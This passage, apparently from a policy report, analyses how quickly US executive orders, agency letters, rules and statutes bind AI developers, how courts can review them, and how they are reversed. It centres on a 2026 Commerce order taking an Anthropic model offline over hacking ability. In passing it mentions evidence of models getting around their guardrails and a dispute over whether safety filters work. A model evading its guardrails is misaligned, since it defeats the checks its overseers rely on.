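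Parliament and the Council also cannot use a veto to make the Commission act. Objecting lets them block a bad threshold, but not replace it with a better one. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10²⁵, they can press it to act, sue it for failing to do so, or ask it to propose a new law.

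## How long an order takes to bind anyone

Premise 3 is that the executive can bind companies sooner than a legislature can. Testing it means measuring three intervals:

1. from the problem to the signature, while officials notice a danger and decide what to do
2. from the signature to the first binding duty on a company or agency, known as the implementation lag
3. from that duty to compliance.

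Because an executive order by itself binds only agencies, the table counts the lag until a company has a duty.

| Instrument | Signed or issued | First duty on a company | Lag | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110: one-off survey | 30 October 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 88 days | one set of answers |
| Biden's Executive Order 14110: regular reports | 30 October 2023 | none | proposed after 317 days; order revoked after 448 | 30 days per set of questions, under the proposal |
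| Trump's Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | none | – | – |
| Trump's Executive Order 14409, on frontier models | 2 June 2026 | none | – | – |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | none | under seven hours |
| Chip rule on remote access | mid-November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | days | 90 days for data centres already above the threshold |
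| EU act on evaluating and fining model developers | 20 July 2026 | 10 August 2026, when the Commission makes a demand | 21 days | varies by case |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 days | none beyond the lag |

The letter was by far the fastest. The chip rule and the EU act also took effect quickly, because each used a power that a legislature had already granted. The three executive orders did worst, and two of them imposed no duty on any AI company. Biden's survey reached companies 88 days after he signed the order, and California's law took only six days longer to take effect after the governor signed it. Companies had to answer the survey only once, while their duties under the California law continue.

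Counting from the governor's signature favours the statute, because a legislature does most of its work before then. But even counting from January 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, California took just under a year to impose a binding duty. At the same point after Biden signed his order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only recently finished taking comments on its proposed reporting rule. California had a head start from a broader bill of Wiener's, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counting that attempt, the state took nearly two years.

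Other legislatures give companies longer to prepare. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026). States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count cited by S&P Global, but this count does not measure how much the laws require.

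### Deciding to act

The interval before the signature varies the most, and it is the hardest to measure because someone has to choose when the problem began. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic three days after the company released Fable 5. Under the same export control statute, the department left Chinese companies free to rent restricted chips abroad for four years after it first controlled those chips. It could have skipped public comment in both cases, so the longer delay came from officials not having decided to close that gap rather than from procedure.

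Executive Order 14409 took some bargaining too. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier outline asked developers for 90 days of access to new models before release, and the White House shelved a draft after companies complained of overregulation. The version Trump signed about two weeks later asked for up to 30 days. Companies lobby the White House much as they lobby Congress, but a president can decide alone, while a bill needs a majority in both chambers.

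### The deadlines in Executive Order 14409

The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in the order. Five were due within 30 days and three within 60. The ninth, prioritising the prosecution of hackers who use AI, had no deadline.

| Task | Due in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies' networks | 2 July | one directive issued on 10 June |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | announced on 14 July |
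| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | 2 July | unclear |
| Prioritise the defence of Pentagon networks | 2 July | unclear |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws | 2 July | unclear |
| Develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities | 1 August | unclear |
| Design the voluntary framework for new models | 1 August | complete on time, according to the White House |
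| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | unclear; recruitment had begun by April |

The directive is the best-documented success. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, issued it eight days after Trump signed the order. It directs federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws first and put off less urgent ones (CISA, 2026). Agencies now have as little as three days to fix a flaw, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*.

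CISA probably did much of the work on the directive before the order, since the directive combines and updates two older ones and CISA described it as partly a response to feedback from agencies. The directive also covers only part of the task. It binds only federal agencies, but Trump had asked for help getting cybersecurity tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

Those agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days to start meeting the new time limits for repairs, CyberScoop reported. The longer period, counted from 10 June, ends on 7 December 2026. The order's main requirement therefore did not have to be met until 188 days after the order was signed on 2 June, even though the agency that carried out the order beat its own deadline by three weeks.

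The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, started 12 days late if its start was the public launch, which K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates to 14 July. It may have started work earlier, since the White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports of flaws. Officials would not name the companies taking part, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN report.

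The voluntary framework is harder to assess. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said it had been complete by the deadline of Saturday 1 August, but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but officials did not plan to release the finished version, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether it did everything Trump had asked for. The threshold that decides which models it covers is classified.

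Several of the unclear tasks would be hard to fail. In the order, Trump told the Pentagon to "prioritize the cyber defense" of its networks by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", which almost any work on network security would satisfy. He also issued a memorandum in June on securing the government's national security systems, but the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-12* (2026) deals with governance and with matching requirements from a 2025 order, so it does not show that the committee responsible had acted on this order.

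Sixty days is quick for a new government process, but the government began restricting new models sooner. Commerce wrote to Anthropic on the tenth day, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 about two weeks later. CNN called the approach "seemingly haphazard" and said it had led to widespread industry calls for more consistent rules.

### How agencies handled earlier AI orders

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined how far agencies had carried out two orders on AI from Trump's first term and a 2020 statute, the AI in Government Act. They broke the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also found that nearly half of the agencies required to publish a list of their AI uses had not done so, including some that demonstrably used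 machine learning.

A requirement that the study could not verify may still have been met, because an agency can finish a report and keep it private. The missing lists are stronger evidence of noncompliance, since the requirement was to publish them. The study also gives no reason to think statutes solve the problem, because one of the three texts was an act of Congress.

An agency can meet a deadline with a document that is not much use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had access to the agencies themselves and reported on 23 of them in December 2023. Twenty had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI in total, but only five of those lists gave complete information about every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors. The first instruction to compile such lists dated from December 2020, three years earlier.

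Agencies did better under Biden's order. Another Stanford group, Meinhardt, Lawrence and colleagues, began tracking its requirements in *By the Numbers* (2023) and counted 150, most due within a year. In September 2024 the GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it checked, which covered AI management and staffing and were due by the end of March. Close attention from the White House probably helped. But these were tasks the government could carry out internally, such as convening a council, issuing guidance to agencies and reviewing hiring rules. The reporting rule for AI companies, the part of the order that needed a lasting legal duty on outsiders, was still only a proposal in September.

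### Where the time goes

Agencies move fastest when they already hold the power they need. CISA could already issue binding directives to other agencies. Attorney General Pam Bondi could assign government lawyers to a task force without anyone's permission, and did so in 29 days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the much harder job of explaining how a consumer protection law could override state AI laws. Its statement came 112 days late and only as a proposal (Inside Privacy, 2026). The EFF argues that the proposal exceeds the commission's authority.

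The Commerce Department faced a similar problem with its conditions on broadband funding. Baker Botts estimated that about $21 billion was at stake, enough to make a lawsuit by an excluded state very likely. Axios called these tough assignments for agencies, which had to devise new policies that could survive in court. A deadline in an order doesn't give an agency legal authority it lacks, and an agency that doubts its authority has good reason to move slowly.

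Writing definitions also takes time. Biden's order included default computing thresholds, which let BIS send out its survey before writing its own definitions. Trump's order left "covered frontier model" undefined, so officials had to develop classified tests and choose a threshold before any developer could know whether its model was covered. A default threshold would have been cruder, but officials could have used it on the first day.

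Shortages of people and money are also part of the explanation. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pushed out more than 19,500 federal technology, data and cybersecurity workers before it launched the US Tech Force, which recruits people for two-year terms and initially aimed to hire 1,000. By late May 2026 it had brought in 10, Defense One reported. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, so an agency that starts recruiting when the president signs an order with a 60-day deadline will usually miss it. The Tech Force uses a faster procedure, but that does not help much if agencies have few recruits. The order also brought no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional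 Research Service.

Consultation explains less of the delay than the other causes do, though critics of rulemaking tend to blame it. BIS took 317 days to propose its reporting rule, then gave the public only a month to comment. It had still not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order about 100 days after comments closed. Consultation inside the government can also be quick. Three departments had to design the voluntary framework in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department, and by the administration's account they finished in 60 days, though it was easier to agree on a framework that no company had to join.

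### Which powers are quick

Premise 3 is true of an order to a named company under an existing statute. BIS used such an order in 2022 to stop Nvidia's sales of two chips to China immediately, and Lutnick's letter took Anthropic's models offline the same evening. Some of that speed comes from the fact that the sender of a letter can leave difficult questions for a court. Lutnick did not have to explain the danger or show in advance that the law covered remote access to a model. A legislature or a rule-writing agency has to deal with such questions before it binds anyone.

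On this record, executive powers are not a fast way to impose new duties on every developer. None of the three executive orders produced a lasting duty of this kind. California produced one in less time, counted from the bill's introduction, than BIS and Biden had for the reporting rule. Congress might well have taken longer than either, so a president facing a deadlocked Congress could still reasonably try an order first. But a slow Congress is no reason to expect an order to produce a binding rule within the year.

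Agencies can make general rules quickly when the legislature has already waived procedural steps or created the underlying duties. Congress exempted export controls from the usual comment process, so BIS can bind every chip seller within days of deciding to act. The European Commission could write its rules on fines in months because the AI Act had already created the fines and the duties they enforce. Creating a new duty under a statute written for another purpose takes much longer.

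Because a letter can take effect faster than a rule, officials have a reason to use letters even when a problem affects the whole industry. Anthropic said other companies' models had the same ability that had worried the government in Fable 5. Commerce could restrict Anthropic's two models by Friday night, but a rule covering every American model with that ability would have needed a definition, a threshold and a firm legal basis.

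## What courts can stop

Premise 4 is that existing statutes already give the executive the power to bind AI companies. Officials judge this first, when they issue an order, and a court considers it only if someone sues. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore last for weeks, or end before any judge rules on it.

### Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman had his Commerce Secretary seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. No statute authorised the seizure, so Truman relied on powers he said the Constitution gave him. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom's *The Pursuit of Justice*. Lawyers still use a test that one of the six set out in a separate opinion. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, divided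 presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority.
3. The action conflicts with the will of Congress. The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

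Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already provided three ways to deal with such a problem, including the seizure of plants that refused compulsory government orders, and Truman had used none of them. Jackson also rejected the argument that sending troops to Korea gave the president command of industry at home.

Section 705 of the DPA probably covers a duty to report on AI models, which would put that duty in the first category. If it does not, the president would need his own constitutional power to demand a private company's test results, and it is hard to name one.

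A model shutdown is harder to place in these categories. Commerce Secretary Lutnick claimed authority under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) when he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. If remote access to a model is not an export, the government could fall back on the second category and argue that the president may keep weapons from foreign spies. That might justify cutting off a Chinese intelligence officer, but it would be a weak reason to cut off a Canadian programmer. Anthropic could even have argued that the order belonged in the third category. Members of Congress told Lutnick that ECRA requires a particular process for controlling emerging technologies, and an order that skipped it would resemble Truman's decision to ignore the statutes on seizure.

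Trump's order against state AI laws combines several actions. A president can tell government lawyers to sue, because bringing lawsuits is executive work. But Congress controls spending, so withholding broadband money from a state over its AI laws falls into the third category if Congress did not allow that condition.

### The end of Chevron deference

Jackson's test depends on what a statute means. For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently. Where a statute expressly gives discretion to an official, judges check that the official stayed within the limits of that discretion.

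This change affects some AI measures more than others. Section 705 expressly gives the president discretion, so the government would still have had a good case for its reporting rule. The Federal Communications Commission could not expect a court to defer to its view on whether communications law covers AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that remote access is not an export, and a judge applying *Loper Bright* would have given little weight to a sudden reversal.

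BIS has more protection from *Loper Bright* than most agencies, although Moloney (2025) worries about the ruling's effect because BIS relies on broad terms such as "national security" to decide which foreign companies to restrict. The ruling interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and Congress exempted ECRA from that statute's provisions on court review.

### The tariff ruling

IEEPA, the 1977 emergency statute, lets a president "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

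They relied mainly on the words of the statute. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, such as investigate, block and prohibit, but never mentions tariffs or duties. A power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and the government could not name another statute in which it did. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA.

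The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant". It is narrow because it concerns taxation, and the justices expressly declined to say what else the power to regulate imports includes. An order stopping foreigners from using an American model would be closer to the powers IEEPA lists, which include prohibiting exports and many other dealings with foreigners. The Court also distinguished section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the basis of the 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 chips.

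The wider argument about old statutes and new uses divided the Court. The major questions doctrine, which Mehra invoked against Biden's reporting requirement, demands clear authorisation from Congress for an extraordinary power. The government has lost several cases under it. It could not cancel $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules, or impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people under a workplace safety law. In the tariff case, the justices split three ways:

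| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, even to emergency statutes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs |

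Chief Justice Roberts rejected the argument that courts should read emergency statutes generously because emergencies are hard to foresee. He quoted Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

### Would the doctrine cover AI?

Justice Gorsuch discussed four clues that help courts decide whether a statute clearly grants a major power. Applied to Lutnick's letter, they give mixed results:

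- **Novelty.** ECRA dates only from 2018, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes its use against the mere use of a model as unprecedented.
- **Past interpretation.** BIS had long taken the opposite view of remote access.
- **Expertise.** Controlling technology with military uses is BIS's ordinary work.
- **Wording.** "Export" is a general term, and ECRA does not mention remote use of software.

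Three of these help a challenger to some extent, but the size of the claimed power helps the government. Lutnick restricted two products of one company, whereas the government told the Court that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. An order using the DPA to require every developer to get a licence before releasing a model would look much more like the cases the government has lost, because it would apply an old statute's general words to a whole industry.

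A challenger would also have to overcome the foreign affairs argument. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that Congress usually means to give presidents flexibility in foreign affairs, so courts should not demand unusually clear wording. He relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court upheld a president's ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other. Gorsuch agreed that the doctrine may be weaker where the president has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. But he pointed out that the ban covered one class of goods and two countries, and that Congress had specified what the president had to find before imposing it.

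That case is a useful comparison because the ban was a kind of export control. An order keeping a hacking model from the intelligence services of a few hostile countries would resemble the ban. Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, which makes the comparison much weaker. Still, three justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs at all, and another three did not rely on it even for tariffs, so a company challenging an export control could not count on five votes to apply the doctrine.

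### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA contains a limit that ECRA lacks. The 1988 Berman Amendment stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in information and "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports, whatever their format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on the amendment to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

The law is unsettled on whether the amendment protects AI models. A chatbot's answer is usually text, and the amendment applies whether or not the trade is commercial. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June shutdown, argued that the models and their answers qualified for the exemption. The government's best reply comes from the Treasury's sanctions rules, which limit the exemption to materials that already exist. A chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks, so providing it looks more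 like a service than like shipping a book. Published model weights already exist, but they are long lists of numbers that people don't read for information.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the shutdown notes that the amendment limits IEEPA but not the export regulations. Officials who want to restrict a model therefore have good reason to call the restriction an export control.

### Models, code and the First Amendment

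The First Amendment limits every statute, including ECRA, so Congress cannot exempt an agency from it. EFF, a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and says those cases helped establish that "code is speech". It argues that controls on AI models raise the same concerns.

The precedents are weaker than the slogan suggests. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for EFF's client, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its controls, and the court never issued a new opinion. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has an important enough reason.

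Nobody can read a large model's weights the way programmers read source code. A developer would have a better free-speech argument about the model's answers, which people do read, or about the choices it made in training the model to give them. Even if a court accepted that argument, the government could say it was restricting a hacking capability, not an opinion. But a worldwide ban on all use of the model, even for writing poems, would be hard to defend as a narrow way to restrict hacking.

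A company can avoid the question of whether a model is speech by alleging retaliation. Its public criticism of the government is plainly speech, which officials may not punish. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won on this ground in a San Francisco court. Its complaint cited decisions striking down Trump's orders against the law firms Jenner & Block and Perkins Coie, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting*. But a company has to prove that officials meant to punish its criticism, and in June several officials said their motive was security.

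### A "Hail Mary pass"

Without the APA, a company that thinks BIS exceeded its statutory powers must ask for ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review. Such claims rarely succeed, as the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) illustrates. BIS had stopped American exports to a textile company in Xinjiang, which it accused of using forced labour. The company argued that ECRA's instructions for the list of restricted companies mentioned weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not human rights.

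The court said that a challenger must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and that an ordinary mistake about the statute's meaning is not enough. ECRA also lets the Commerce Department take any other action needed to carry out the Act, unless a law prohibits it, and the court read this provision broadly. The court deferred further to the agency because the case involved foreign policy and national security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, four years before he wrote the ruling that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

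The Supreme Court endorsed the strict test in 2025 in *NRC v. Texas*, in which Texas and a group of landowners challenged a licence to store nuclear waste. The Court called claims under this test "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The majority said the challengers had presented a typical argument about an agency's authority as something more serious. Legal experts quoted in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) thought the ruling might make illegal executive action harder to challenge generally.

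This test would have protected some of the weakest parts of Lutnick's letter. His worldwide restriction went well beyond the military-intelligence users named in BIS's regulations, but the D.C. Circuit doubts that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own regulations. The dispute over whether remote access is an "export" is about the meaning of a word, and the Supreme Court said such arguments usually fail. Anthropic's best statutory argument would probably have been that Lutnick violated a specific command from Congress by skipping the process ECRA requires for emerging technologies.

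The government's legal theory could therefore have survived in court even if it was wrong. A challenger to a DPA reporting rule would have been in a better position, because ECRA's exemption does not cover DPA rules.

### How an unlawful order can still work

A company can disobey an order it believes is unlawful and challenge it in court when the government prosecutes. Few will try this with export controls, because wilfully violating ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison. The company also has little time to get a judge's opinion first. Anthropic had 90 minutes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Legion said in its lawsuit that it had obeyed "under threat of enforcement consequences", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

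Courts are slow by comparison. The steel case moved unusually fast and still took 55 days from seizure to ruling, about three times as long as Fable 5 was offline. In the tariff cases, lower courts ruled against Trump but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That was more than ten months after Trump announced the tariffs on nearly all trading partners. By then, the government said, it had used them to obtain trade deals with China, Britain and Japan. The ruling ended the tariffs' legal basis under IEEPA, but Kavanaugh thought the president could reimpose most of them under other statutes.

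The government can also end a lawsuit by withdrawing the order. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot when nothing remains for the court to fix. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (D.C. Circuit, 2007), for example, a company challenged the State Department's policy of refusing its applications to export weapons, arguing that the APA applied to such refusals. It appealed after an unfavourable ruling. On 6 April 2007, with the appeal pending, the department told the company that it would end the policy in two weeks and consider each application individually. On 4 May the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and, with both sides' support, set aside the lower court's judgment.

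The company got what it needed, and erasing the judgment removed a precedent that other exporters might have feared. But the court never decided whether the APA applied. Eighteen years later, the State Department's arms-export office still considered its rules exempt, according to a former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025).

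Legion's case ended similarly, with Legion dropping its suit after Anthropic's models became available again. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the private settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Other developers therefore learned that Commerce could switch off a model without learning how to avoid such an order.

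Withdrawing an order does not always end a case. The government must show that it is not reasonably likely to repeat the conduct, and in 2007 the company offered no evidence that the government would. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because officials had not shown they would not put him back for the same reasons. An AI company could use that ruling to continue its lawsuit after an order is withdrawn, especially if officials had reserved the right to restrict its models again.

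The company would still have to want a ruling, and it might not, because AI developers depend on the government for contracts, export licences and early warning of threats. Officials can withhold these without giving a reason. EFF says the Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic sent other companies a clear signal to do what the government wants. Anthropic did sue over those sanctions, but in June it negotiated and left the lawsuit to a customer. The tariff cases were also brought by seven small businesses and twelve states rather than by the largest companies.

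### Can a judge second-guess a security finding?

Defenders of executive power can reply that courts should be cautious. A judge has no laboratory to test a jailbreak, and may be unable to discuss secret evidence with the company's lawyers. Wrongly restoring a model could also do more harm than wrongly leaving it offline. The developer and its customers lose money for a few weeks if the model stays offline, but criminals might use a restored model to hack a hospital before the government can appeal.

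This is a good argument for leaving an urgent order in place for a few days, but not for avoiding the legal questions. A judge can decide whether remote access is an export without knowing how dangerous Fable 5 was. In the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, Roberts wrote for three justices that they claimed "no special competence" in economics or foreign affairs, but the Court decided what IEEPA meant.

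Factual questions are harder. For example, Rozenshtein thought the case for a complete ban depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked, and a judge would be unwise to settle that alone. But even a judge who isn't an expert on hacking could ask the government to put its reasons in writing, examine secret evidence privately, and check whether officials had treated similar models the same way.

ECRA does not clearly let judges review emergency restrictions on models, since Congress removed the ordinary route to judicial review. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress should explicitly authorise such restrictions and let courts review them. He would put the burden of proof on the government and have an order lapse if officials missed their deadlines for justifying it.

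## Reversal by the next administration or the same one

Cancelling an order can take one signature, but it does not undo what companies, agencies and foreign governments have already done in response. This weakens premise 5, that the executive can easily undo its mistakes.

### How officials undo each kind of act

| Act | Who can undo it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | the president | sign a new order, with no duty to give reasons |
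| Letter to one company | the agency that sent it | send another letter |
| Export control rule | the Commerce Department | issue a new rule, without having to take comments first |
| Final rule under the ordinary procedure | the agency | propose the repeal, take comments and explain it |
| Statute | the legislature | pass another statute |

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to repeal a rule, just as it does to make one. The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Regulators thought drivers would detach the belts, but they never explained why they did not require airbags instead.

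In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court applied the same principle to a policy that had never been a formal rule. A 2012 memorandum under President Obama protected from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. The Trump administration moved to end the programme in 2017. Nearly three years later, the Court set that decision aside by five votes to four because officials had not properly considered keeping part of the programme, or what would happen to the roughly 700,000 people relying on it.

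A president revoking an order does not face this test, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. Commerce is also largely exempt from it when changing export controls. The quickest powers to use are therefore also the easiest to reverse, although Commerce took 18 months to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule after it stopped enforcing the rule.

Biden's reporting rule for AI companies would have been harder to reverse if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had finished it, because Trump's officials would probably have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it. Congress could have acted faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets simple majorities cancel a recent rule with the president's signature. The agency then cannot issue substantially the same rule again without a new statute.

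### The end of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The order's purpose section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI. Trump told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders, so the review came after the decision.

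Three days later he set out a policy, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to identify any action under Biden's order that might conflict with this policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "consistent with applicable law". An agency that could not finish at once had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

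That wording was necessary because revoking an order does not cancel what agencies have done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains. AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, for example, could not tell whether certain visa policies for skilled workers and entrepreneurs would survive.

| Part of Biden's policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
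| Instruction to make AI developers report | ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed rule on regular reports | BIS never finalised it |
| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | the budget office rewrote it in April 2025 and kept most of it |
| AI Safety Institute | the Commerce Department renamed and refocused it in June 2025 |
| National emergency over cyber activity, declared in 2015 | still in force in March 2025 |
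| Threshold of 10²⁶ training operations | California used the same figure in its 2025 law |

The emergency survived because President Obama had declared it in a separate order, which Biden's order only amended. Trump confirmed this to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). So although he cancelled Biden's instructions, he kept the legal basis Biden had used for rules on foreign customers of American computing power.

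### What agencies, companies and states kept

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), dated 3 April, replaced Biden's guidance ten days after Trump's deadline. Agencies still had to appoint a chief AI officer, list their uses of AI and test risky systems before using them. The new guidance merged two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact AI", and required agencies to disclose any exemptions they granted. Its list of presumed high-impact uses no longer included election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new approach as more flexible and agency-driven.

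The AI in Government Act of 2020 helps explain this continuity. It required guidance of this kind, so Trump could rewrite the guidance but could not simply abolish it. His rewrite was modest, but it moved the deadline for agencies to bring risky systems into line from 1 December 2024 to April 2026.

In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A year later, CAISI was testing the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

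Companies also kept submitting models voluntarily. By May 2026 the leading models were already going through CAISI's tests, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). States could set their own requirements, and California's law made some safety reporting compulsory for the largest developers less than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order.

Most of what survived had support outside Biden's order, from Congress, the companies or a state. The federal reporting duty did not, and it was the only part of the order that could have forced a reluctant developer to tell the government about its most capable models.

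### One administration changes its mind

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers", but the administration later moved partway back toward more cautious governance. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the change to evidence of models getting around their guardrails, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some of these facts were new, so the change was not simply inconsistency.

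The new policy nearly failed on the day it was due to begin. On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order the following afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

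Trump said he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and one of Axios's sources said the president "just hates regulation". Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could become a licensing system. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites some people as saying that several chief executives could not attend. Attendance cannot have been the only reason for the postponement, because Trump objected to the text and later signed a revised version without a ceremony.

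He signed it on 2 June, 12 days after the cancellation. BGR, a lobbying firm, found only two notable differences from the May draft: the shorter review period and a formal role for the Commerce Secretary in the consultations. The clause ruling out compulsory licensing was already in the leaked draft. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger dispute.

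The 12-day delay in signing the order did little harm, but ten days after the signing Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the review process was now clearly "not voluntary at all". Between 20 May and 12 June, the White House planned a voluntary review, dropped it, revived it in a shorter form, and then backed a compulsory restriction on Anthropic. The May draft was not the only order to stall. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration also drafted one to create a self-regulatory body for leading developers.

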